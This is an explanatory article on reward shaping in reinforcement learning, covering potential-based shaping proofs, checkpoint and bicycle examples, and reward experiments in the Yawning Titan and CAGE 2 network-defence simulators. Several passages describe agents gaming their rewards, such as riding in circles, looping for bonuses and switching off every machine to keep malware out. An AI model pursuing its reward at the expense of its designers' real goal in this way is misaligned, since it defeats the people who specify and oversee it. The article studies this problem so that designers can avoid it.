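# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: how much it decides, and how it changes what agents pursue

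## Reward functions, shaping and the network-defence simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function, and a person usually writes it. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the original one to help the agent learn faster. Designers use it in robotics, video games and computer network defence. The extra rewards can also change what the agent ends up doing. Researchers need experiments to tell how much these rewards affect the outcome compared with other design choices, such as the architecture (the form and size of the agent's neural network).

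In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained many programs to defend the same simulated network against the same scripted attacker, using one of two reward functions. The first gives +1 at every step that leaves the network with no compromised hosts, and 0 otherwise. The second gives −1 at every step for each compromised host. Both seem like sensible ways to express the goal of keeping the attacker out. The two groups of defenders used the same learning algorithm and the same small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. When the defender moved before the attacker, those trained on the first reward spent about 99 of every 100 steps placing decoys, while those trained on the second spent about 40 steps on decoys and 60 on restoring machines.

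### States, actions and returns

A network of two hosts, A and B, is enough to define the terms. The attacker gets in at A and can reach B only through A. The state is the situation at a given moment, here which hosts the attacker holds (neither, A, B or both). The actions are what the defender can do in one step, which is wait, restore A or restore B. The environment is everything outside the defender, including the attacker. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a reward.

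Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) describe the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. It assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the network got there. Real defenders usually see only part of the state, through an observation such as a list of alerts, which may miss an intruder. The model then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process.

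An agent that cared only about the next reward would never accept a cost now for safety later, so training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the number of compromised hosts over five steps is 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The defender with the clean-network reward receives 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, for a return of 1 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.66. The defender that loses one point per compromised host at each step receives 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, for a return of about −3.25. In their main experiments, Bates and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and ran episodes (single runs from a fresh start) of 100 steps, so a reward on the last step still counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value when measured from the first.

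A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. One policy for the two-host network is "restore A if the attacker holds it, otherwise restore B if the attacker holds that, otherwise wait". More generally, a policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under a given reward function, so changing the reward function may change which policy is optimal.

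A designer could write the policy for two hosts as a table. Fifty hosts, each either clean or compromised, have about a million billion combinations, so a neural network has to replace the table. The security experiments train it with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable and limiting how much each update can change the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the return that would follow each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

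### Why designers add rewards

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If it has 145 actions to choose from and earns a reward only after three particular actions in a row, it will succeed about once in three million attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. The basic case for shaping is that the designer can reward the agent for getting closer, so that the algorithm can favour some actions before the agent first succeeds.

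An agent receives a sparse reward only in a few defined states. A dense reward has many terms and gives graded feedback at most steps. Hicks and colleagues give a typical dense example for network defence, in which the agent receives −2 when the attacker compromises a host, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening.

Speed is one reason to add the extra terms, but Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022) had another in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*. They penalised their defender for its actions because otherwise it could win by disconnecting every machine from the network. The penalty gives the agent information about the goal that a count of infections leaves out. The designer must also decide how many infections are as bad as one disconnection, and few people could defend an exact figure.

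An agent can receive a sparse reward often. In a fifty-host network, only one in a million billion combinations of clean and compromised hosts is entirely clean, so a reward for a clean network is about as sparse as a reward can be. But the defender starts each episode in or near that state and can earn the reward from the beginning. Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for network defence partly for this reason. The usual argument for shaping is weaker here than for a robot arm that must stack several blocks before it earns anything, so Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

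Any dense reward, even one written from scratch, equals a sparse reward plus the difference between the two. For example, "−1 per compromised host" equals "+1 for a clean network" plus a term that is −1 when the network is clean and minus the number of compromised hosts otherwise. That term is a shaping reward, so the theory of shaping applies to it, including a 1999 theorem that identifies a class of additions that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

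### From the designer's aim to the trained agent

People who argue about reward design often conflate four things: the true objective (what the designer wants), the reward function as written, the policy that is optimal for that function, and the policy that training produces. Each can differ from the next, and shaping can widen any of these gaps.

The true objective in network defence is roughly that attackers do as little damage as possible while ordinary users carry on working. No simulator computes that, so the written reward is a proxy. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe a case where the proxy is poor, in which an agent meant to keep malware off all systems does so by switching them all off. A smaller mismatch comes from timing. Many simulators compute the reward only after the attacker and then the defender have moved. If the attacker takes a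 host and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. On a real network the attacker would have had the machine for a while, perhaps long enough to copy something.

The reward function and the environment together mathematically determine which policies are optimal, but designers can still misjudge which policies those are. Suppose that one policy leaves exactly one host compromised for ten steps, while another keeps the network clean for five steps and then has three hosts compromised for the other five. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for each step with a clean network gives the first policy 0 and the second 5. A penalty of 1 per compromised host per step gives them −10 and −15, which reverses the ranking. Which policy a security team would prefer depends on what the hosts do, and neither reward includes that information.

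Training then has to find a good policy from a limited number of attempts, using a neural network that only approximates the quantities it estimates, so it may stop well short of the optimum. Bates and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy but can still change how learning proceeds, because the algorithm has different numbers to fit. Proving that a shaping reward preserves the optimal policy therefore does not show that the trained agent will behave the same with it as without it.

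Average reward per episode, the common way of scoring agents in this field, mostly hides these gaps because it measures only how well the trained policy does on the written reward. It also can't be used to compare agents trained on different rewards, since over 100 steps a perfect defender totals 100 under the clean-network reward and 0 under the per-host penalty. Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised hosts directly, both during and at the end of each step, whatever reward the agent trained on.

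### Yawning Titan

Agents that learn from mistakes cannot practise on a live network, so researchers train them in cyber gyms, which are simulated networks with a defending program (the blue agent) and an attacking one (the red agent). However, *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that agents trained in one of the most popular gyms are not used in operational settings. Most of the security evidence on reward design comes from two gyms.

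Yawning Titan, which the UK government developed, is the more abstract. Andrew and colleagues, who introduced it, represent the network as a graph in which nodes are hosts and a line between two nodes means that an attacker on one can try to reach the other. It does not model operating systems, passwords or protocols. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) compares several simulators and describes Yawning Titan as having a single type of node. Each node has a vulnerability score, a flag for whether it is cut off from the network, a record of whether it is compromised, and a record of whether the defender has noticed.

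Whether an ordinary attack succeeds depends on the attacker's skill and the node's vulnerability, which both run up to 1:

attack score = 100 × skill² ÷ (skill + 1 − vulnerability)

An attack succeeds if its score is at least as high as a random number the simulator draws between 0 and 100. An attacker of skill 1 scores 100 against a node of vulnerability 1, so it never fails, and 50 against a node of vulnerability 0, so it succeeds half the time.

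The full set of defensive actions includes scanning for intruders, reducing a node's vulnerability, resetting it, isolating it and setting up deceptive nodes. Bates and colleagues let the defender only scan the network or restore a node. In an extended version it can also place a decoy, which imitates the bait that real defenders use to detect and delay intruders. Their network is a straight line of between 2 and 50 nodes with a fixed entry point. Every node has vulnerability 1, and the attacker attacks on 90% of its turns and idles on the rest. *Less is more?* (2025) describes the same layout and the same two sets of actions.

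Neither study lets the defender isolate a node. This simplification is reasonable, but it affects what the experiments can show about rewards. A defender that cannot disconnect machines cannot fall into the trivial solution that Andrew and colleagues guarded against, so a reward that does not penalise actions is safer here than it would be with the full set of actions.

### CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE

CAGE 2 is the second of the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenges, a series of public competitions, and runs on a simulator called CybORG. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describe it in detail in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets: five user machines, an enterprise subnet with three servers and the defender's own host, and an operational subnet with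 three hosts and the operational server, which must keep running. The attacker begins each episode with full control (root access) of one user machine, and the defender can never remove the attacker from that machine.

To do serious damage, the attacker has to find the hosts on a subnet, identify the services a host runs, exploit one of those services, escalate to root access, and repeat this across subnets until it can disrupt the operational server. The competition used three scripted attackers. "B-line" has the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the server. "Meander" does not have the layout and takes over each subnet before moving to the next. "Sleep" does nothing, which tests whether a defender responds to threats that aren't there.

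The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. Two of them, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, don't target a particular host. The other 143 come from eleven types of action that can each be applied to any of the 13 hosts: analysing the host, placing one of eight kinds of decoy on it, removing the attacker, or restoring the machine. Removal fails if the attacker has root access. Restoring works even then, but it interrupts whatever the machine was doing.

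Its reward is dense, and every term is a penalty, so the best possible total is zero. At each step the defender loses 0.1 for each ordinary host and 1 for each server on which the attacker has root access, not counting the host where the attacker starts. It also loses 1 if it used the restore action and 10 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

CybORG is slow and has bugs. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including one that meant the penalty for an exploited host was applied reliably only for certain types of exploit. So the reward a program gives can also differ from the one its designers specified. *CybORG++* provides a debugged version of CAGE 2 and a separate lightweight reimplementation, MiniCAGE, which can simulate many copies of the network at once on a single processor. In the paper's benchmarks, MiniCAGE ran about 15 to 950 times faster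 than the original, depending on the size of the job.

To check that MiniCAGE behaves like CAGE 2, Emerson and colleagues ran three scripted defenders against two scripted attackers in both simulators, for 500 episodes per pairing. The total rewards agreed almost perfectly, which is good evidence that the ordinary mechanics match. It is weaker evidence that the simulators match for agents that learn, since these may find unusual simulator behaviour that the scripted agents never trigger.

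Descriptions of MiniCAGE's action space also differ. Bates and colleagues, who ran their CAGE experiments in MiniCAGE, describe it as identical to the original's. Emerson and colleagues write that they merged the decoys into a single action per host, which automatically deploys the strongest one. By the same count as before, that would leave 54 actions instead of 145 and make the search much easier for an untrained agent.

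## When an added reward changes the best behaviour

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes two agents that learned the wrong behaviour because of sensible-looking bonuses. One was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in circles. The other, a soccer robot, received a reward for touching the ball and stayed beside it, touching it repeatedly.

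Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then steer it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. Klassen (2016) reproduces their description of the result in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", because the agent earned the bonus on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the half that took it further away.

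The soccer story is harder to confirm. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller describe a simulated team for the 1998 RoboCup competition whose players earned credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it, but they report no player that exploited this. Perhaps it happened in an earlier version. Their published scoring system would have made the trick nearly worthless, because they scaled its terms so that each outweighs all the less important ones combined. Unlike the bicycle's bonus, the kicking term has a limit. It changes a player's score by at most a hundredth of a point, however often the player kicks the ball, while a goal is worth a whole point.

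### A bonus at a checkpoint

In a small task, we can calculate when a bonus changes the best behaviour. The agent starts at S and can move to a checkpoint, C. From C it can move to the goal or back to S. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and no other move is rewarded. Each move takes one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. From S, going straight to the goal is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and moving back and forth between S and C forever is worth 0.

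Now the designer adds a bonus of 2 for each arrival at C. Going straight to the goal is worth 2 + 9.5 = 11.5. An agent that never finishes arrives at C on every other step, and its bonuses sum to

2 + 2γ² + 2γ⁴ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 20.5

The best policy is now to never reach the goal.

A smaller bonus would have been harmless. With a bonus of b, looping beats finishing when b ÷ (1 − γ²) is greater than b + 10γ, which simplifies to

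b > 10 × (1 − γ²) ÷ γ

When the discount factor γ is 0.95, the threshold is about 1.03. At 0.99, the value Bates and colleagues used for network defence, it falls to about 0.20 because later bonuses are discounted less. Raising the discount factor to make an agent plan further ahead can therefore make a safe bonus unsafe.

Klassen gives an undiscounted example in which an agent moves along a row of states, losing 1 for each move and getting 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, so a step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and if it does this for long enough, it earns more than it would by finishing.

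Paying the checkpoint bonus only once per episode would stop the loop, but even a single bonus can change the best route. Suppose the agent could also move directly from S to the goal in one step. That route would be worth 10, while the route through C would be worth 9.5. A single bonus of 2 raises the value of the route through C to 11.5, so the agent should now take it instead.

### Paying for changes in potential

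Ng and colleagues' solution is to take back, when the agent leaves a state, what it received for arriving there. The designer assigns every state a number, called its potential and written Φ. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives the discounted change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the checkpoint task, let C have a potential of 2, and S and the goal a potential of 0. Arriving at C adds 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 to the reward. Leaving C subtracts 2 one step later, which is also 1.9 when discounted back to S, so the added rewards in each loop sum to zero. Going straight to the goal is worth 1.9 + 0.95 × (10 − 2) = 9.5, the same as without shaping.

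| Added reward | Finish at once | Loop for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0 |
| 1 for each arrival at C | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| 2 for each arrival at C | 11.5 | 20.5 |
| Potential of 2 at C | 9.5 | 0 |

Adding a shaping reward of this form provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

To prove it, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the first three shaping rewards with their discounts:

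[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. After n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. That leaves

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so the shaping reward subtracts the same amount from every policy and cannot change their order.

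This argument doesn't depend on what the agent can observe, so it also covers a network defender that sees only a list of alerts, even if the simulator computes the potential from the true state of the hosts. Klassen points out that the result extends to policies that are good but not optimal. A policy that is one point short of the optimum without shaping is still one point short with it.

Klassen's slides prove the theorem in a different way, using the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. If Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the value with shaping is

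Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

At C, for instance, finishing at once is worth 10 without shaping, and looping once before finishing is worth 0.95² × 10, or about 9.03. With the potential of 2, both values fall by 2, to 8 and 7.03, so the gap between them stays the same.

The γ in the shaping formula has to match the one in the agent's return. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), arriving at C adds 2 to the reward and leaving subtracts 2 a step later. The later loss is discounted, so each loop gives a net gain of 0.1. With a potential of 2 at C, this gain is too small to change the best behaviour, but once the potential exceeds about 20.5, looping forever gives a higher return than finishing.

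### Choosing the potentials

The theorem allows any bounded potential function, including a useless one. Klassen's slides suggest using a potential that approximates the best return available from each state. If the potential exactly equalled that return, the best shaped return from every state would be zero, and the agent could pick the right action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent, but a rough guess is often available.

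One of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, which Klassen describes, is a square grid where the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal in the opposite corner. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a reasonable potential for each square is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal has a potential of −10.

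In a harder version, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, which makes five subgoals in all. Distance to the goal is a poor guide by itself here, because the agent may have to move away from the goal to reach the next flag. The potential therefore also depends on the number of subgoals completed, n. With t as an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, it is

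Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5

If t is 40, an agent with two flags has a potential of −20, and collecting the third raises it to −12. The agent can't get this increase twice, because the state records which flags it already has.

### What happens with other added rewards

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any shaping reward that does not have the potential-based form, there is some task in which adding it makes the agent's best policy suboptimal for the original reward. Such a reward may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in other tasks.

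For example, the checkpoint bonus of 1 is not potential-based, yet finishing is still worth 10.5, compared with 10.3 for looping. If the goal reward were 9 instead of 10, finishing would be worth 9.55 and looping would be better. A designer therefore has to know the size of the goal reward to tell whether this bonus is safe, whereas potential-based shaping is safe whatever the goal reward is.

Later work covers individual tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that every non-trivial environment has some safe additions that cannot be written in potential-based form. This is consistent with the converse, since an addition that is safe in one environment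 may be unsafe in another.

The theorem does not cover the two rewards that Bates and colleagues compared. Moving from "+1 for a clean network" to "−1 per compromised host" adds a term that depends on how many hosts are compromised at each step, whether or not that number has just changed. Before discounting, a host that stays compromised for fifty steps adds five times the penalty of one that stays compromised for ten, so the total penalty depends on the policy. The two rewards might still have the same optimal policy on a particular network, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

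A designer who wanted to count compromised hosts and keep the theorem's guarantee could set the potential to minus the number of compromised hosts. With γ at 0.99, the defender would then lose 0.99 when the attacker takes a host and gain 1 when it restores the host. While the host remained compromised, the defender would receive 0.01 per step because of discounting. Discounted back to the step when the attacker gets in, these amounts sum to zero however long the intrusion lasts.

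A potential-based shaping reward is safe because it doesn't change the best behaviour, but for the same reason it can't determine which intrusions the agent should treat as worse. Anyone who believes that three compromised hosts are worse than one has to include that in the main reward, where it will and should affect the best behaviour. The penalties that Andrew and colleagues gave their defender for its own actions were also meant to change the best behaviour, so making them potential-based would have defeated their purpose.

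### When episodes end

The proof assumes that the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If an episode stops after n steps, the term has not yet shrunk to zero, and the agent can influence which state it stops in.

Suppose that the checkpoint task stops after three steps and that C has a potential of 12. An agent that goes straight to the goal still gets 9.5. An agent that goes from S to C, back to S and then to C again gets 0.95³ × 12, or about 10.3, because the episode ends before it leaves C and the potential is subtracted. It therefore does better by avoiding the goal.

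The fix is to treat the potential as zero when the episode ends, whatever the state. Arriving at C on the last step then gives no reward, and the looping agent's total is zero again. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with extending potential-based shaping to episodes of finite length.

The same mistake would matter in network defence. Over a 100-step episode with γ at 0.99, discounting reduces the leftover term to about 37% of its value. If the potential is based on compromised hosts, leaving out the correction would subtract an extra 0.37 from the defender's return for every host still compromised at the end. The defender would then have a reason to clean up compromised hosts just before the episode stops.

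A non-zero potential at the end of an episode is sometimes harmless. In Klassen's row of states, the goal has a potential of 9, but rewards are undiscounted and every completed episode ends at the goal, so all policies that finish receive the same extra amount.

Adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy, unless the agent has no control over how long the episode lasts. Bates and colleagues, for example, used fixed-length episodes, so an extra point per step would give every defender the same extra total.

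Adding a constant reward or penalty to every step can change the best behaviour when the agent can end the episode. Suppose an agent can quit immediately for 0 points or work for 20 steps and receive 10 points at the end, without discounting. Working is better. If the designer subtracts 1 point per step to encourage speed, working yields 10 − 20 = −10, and quitting becomes better. Any penalty above half a point per step has this effect.

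A positive constant can instead make an agent put off finishing. In the checkpoint task, a reward of 1 for every step makes looping forever worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, while going straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.95 × 11 = 11.45.

The two mistakes are the same. Adding a reward of 1 at every step is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of −20 in every state, since 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1. This would leave the best behaviour unchanged if the last step counted as a move to a potential of zero, but that step would then have to add 20 instead of 1. With that change, finishing at once is worth 29.5 and looping is worth 20, a gap of 9.5, as in the original task.

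Robotics researchers often use constant rewards to teach a robot not to fall over. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that receives an "alive" reward at each step while it learns to kick a ball. The designers cut that reward to a tenth until the robot touches the ball, so that it would gain little by standing still. They also added a potential-based reward for balance. Their other posture rewards fade towards zero as the robot begins to fall, when it most needs feedback.

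### Turning advice into potentials

People often find it easier to give advice about actions ("go right here") than to assign a number to every state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) traces a series of attempts to turn such advice into shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The terms still cancel except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Suppose that going right is worth 5 and has a potential of 3, while going up is worth 4 and has a potential of 0. The shaped values are 2 and 4, so going up looks better. The agent has to add the potentials back before it compares the actions, which gives 5 and 4 again. An algorithm that estimates a value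 for each action, such as DQN, can do this directly, but PPO has no such estimates to correct.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) let the potentials change during training:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential function at time t. The sum still cancels because the shaping reward subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. If C has a potential of 2 when the agent arrives and an update then raises it to 5, the shaping reward still subtracts 2 when the agent leaves. If a program used the current value instead, it would subtract 5, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

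Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) combined the two ideas in a method called dynamic potential-based advice. The adviser provides any reward for actions, and the agent learns a potential function from it while it learns the task. The method trains Φ like a value function, using the negative of the advice as its reward. Once Φ settles, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice, so the shaping reward equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this could not change the optimal policy if Φ started at zero everywhere, because there would then be nothing to add back.

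Behboudian and colleagues showed that the claim is wrong. When they added up the shaping rewards from time t onward, the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), was left over. This potential may be zero at the start of training, but the method has changed it by time t, and it differs between actions. The claim also conflicts with the method's ability to make the shaping reward equal any advice. The agent then trains on the original reward plus an arbitrary bonus, which can change the best behaviour, as it did for the bicycle agent.

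The flaw had gone unnoticed because the original experiments used only good advice. In one, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. In the other, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the advice rewarded it for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both experiments and also found that the advice sped up learning. They then showed that the method can settle on a suboptimal policy when the advice is misleading.

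They also worked out the missing correction, which is to add the current potential back. This restores the optimal policy, but in their experiments the corrected method no longer learned faster from good advice. The likely reason is that the advice influences the choice between actions through the potential, so adding the potential back removes most of that influence.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), biases the agent's choices towards the advice at the start of training and gradually reduces the bias to zero, rather than trying to make the advice cancel. As Forbes and colleagues describe it, the agent multiplies the expected return from the advice by a weight that starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode. If the designer sets the fade to last 1,000 episodes, the weight is 0.5 after 500 episodes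 and 0 from the thousandth onwards, so only the original reward matters from then on.

In Behboudian and colleagues' experiments, PIES learned faster when the advice was useful and still reached the optimal policy when it was misleading. But PIES is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only after the advice is gone, whereas shaping with a fixed potential preserves it throughout training. If the agent learned a bad habit from the advice, it needs enough remaining training to unlearn it, and a designer with a fixed computing budget has to guess how much that is.

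### Safe rewards for exploration

Forbes and colleagues tested several of these ideas on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must do many things right before scoring anything. Agents usually need an exploration bonus to make progress. A common choice, random network distillation, rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. This bonus can distract the agent, as the bonus in the bicycle example did. Researchers have seen agents in this game seek out danger for its novelty, a habit they named "dancing with skulls".

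One way to keep an exploration bonus from changing the optimal policy is to subtract the accumulated bonus on the last step of the episode. Another is to subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. Both methods make the total bonus independent of what the agent does, as potential-based shaping requires. Forbes and colleagues compared agents trained with these methods and with PIES against one that kept its exploration bonus. None of the three methods did better than the plain bonus, although all three preserve the optimal policy in theory.

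Cancelling a bonus with a late penalty works badly in long episodes, probably partly because the penalty has to be larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000.

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), an alternative to potential-based shaping, adjusts an exploration bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best. Suppose one action is worth 10 under the original reward and another is worth 7. Potential-based shaping has to add the same total bonus to both, while ADOPS allows different bonuses as long as the first action stays ahead. If exploration adds 1 to the first action and 6 to the second, their values become 11 and 13, which puts the second action ahead. ADOPS then reduces the second bonus until that action's value is just below 11. If exploration adds only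 3 to the second action, its value is 10, and ADOPS changes nothing.

This requires knowing what each action is worth under the original reward, which the agent is still learning, so in practice ADOPS uses the agent's current estimates. The proof is for an ideal version that uses the true values. Early in training, when the estimates are poor, the method may cut a harmless bonus or let a harmful one through. In Montezuma's Revenge, it still outperformed both the plain exploration bonus and the earlier safe methods.

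*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards or guidance change during training. Some learn from human feedback, others from the agent's own value estimates or from a large pretrained model. The survey separates methods that add to the original reward from those that replace it, and the 1999 theorem applies only to the first group.

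Bahrpeyma also examines whether the guarantees hold in modern training software. Many algorithms, including DQN, store past steps and train on them repeatedly. If the potentials have changed since the agent took a step, the stored shaping reward may no longer match the rewards around it. Software that rescales rewards during training can cause a similar mismatch, because it may scale the amount added for entering a state differently from the amount subtracted for leaving it. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers do not yet know how fast a shaping reward can change before it destabilises the agent learning from it.

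## Why rewards with the same best behaviour still train different agents

Changing the reward without changing the optimal policy can still affect which actions the agent tries during training, how quickly it credits early decisions for a later success, and the size of the numbers its neural network has to fit.

### Starting values and exploration

An agent that learns action values needs a starting estimate for each action, usually zero. In 2003, Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such an agent as adding the potential to its starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko build on this result in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

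The proof is short for Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN. After each move, Q-learning corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Suppose that one agent receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates of zero. A second agent receives no shaping, but its estimates in each state start at Φ(s). The first agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

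The second agent's estimates are higher by Φ, so its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so both agents make the same correction after the same move, and their estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents rank the actions in the same order.

A fixed potential therefore works as a first guess, and a good guess can save a lot of time. Suppose the goal is ten moves away and only the last move earns a reward. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last move, the second success also changes the one before it, and the first move gets no credit until the tenth success. If the potential equals the best return available from each state, the agent gets a penalty immediately after a wrong move.

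Even this ideal potential works badly with the wrong starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25 × 25 grid, where the best action in each state had a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative one. When the estimates started at 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to try them all. When they started at −1, the agent could settle on a mediocre action it had tried early. Neither agent converged within 100,000 steps. Starting at zero made learning fast but unsteady, because untried actions had the same estimated value as the best ones. Changing the starting estimate by 0.01 fixed the unsteadiness.

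Adding a constant to the potential can also change what the agent learns first. With γ at 0.99, moving from a potential of 5 to 5.4 gives a shaping reward of about +0.35. If we add 45 to both potentials, the same step gives 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.10. Later rewards make up for this, so the optimal policy doesn't change, but a new agent will at first learn to avoid the step. Müller and Kudenko suggest choosing the constant to suit the starting estimates and the usual reward. They warn that the constant can give the wrong incentive on moves that end an episode, where the potential has to be zero.

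### Multiplying or dividing every reward

Dividing every reward by ten divides every policy's return by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A Q-learning agent whose estimates start at zero would also behave the same, since all its estimates would be a tenth as large.

PPO is more sensitive to the scale of rewards. It usually trains one network to choose actions and another to predict returns, and adds a small bonus for choosing actions more randomly. If rewards shrink to a tenth, the squared prediction errors shrink to a hundredth, while the randomness bonus stays the same size. Unless the software rescales these terms, the balance between them changes and the agent solves a slightly different problem.

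*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) tested the effect of reward scale on CAGE 2. The study started from the competition's winning defender, a PPO agent that always places the most effective decoy available on a host. This agent's 100-step score against the B-line attacker fell from −13.8 to −16.0 after the organisers fixed two bugs in the simulator, so Bates and colleagues used a retrained version as their baseline.

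For each reward and each of the two active attackers, they trained 15 agents from scratch for 75,000 episodes. They then tested the agents over 1,000 episodes, always scoring them with the original penalties. The average scores for 100-step episodes were:

| Reward used in training | B-line attacker | Meander attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
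| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the larger penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| +0.1 on steps without a penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| +1 on steps without a penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |
| Original penalties plus a curiosity bonus | −18.1 | −19.0 |

Against B-line, scaling all the penalties up or down made no significant difference to the final score, but it did affect how quickly the agents learned. Agents with larger penalties led for the first 10,000 episodes, and those with smaller penalties took the longest to catch up.

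Against Meander, the agents with the smaller penalties stayed behind the baseline, by 1.5 points in 30-step episodes, 8.1 in 50-step episodes and 26.7 in 100-step episodes. The standard deviation of their 100-step score was only 4.8, so a few very bad episodes can't explain the low average.

Bates and colleagues suggest that small, infrequent penalties gave the agents too weak a signal to learn efficiently. This fits the slow learning against B-line, but it explains the results against Meander less fully, because scores there levelled off. It also doesn't explain why agents did almost as badly when only the larger penalties increased and the penalty for losing an ordinary host stayed the same. Changing the ratios between penalties can change the best policy, so this version doesn't test learning alone.

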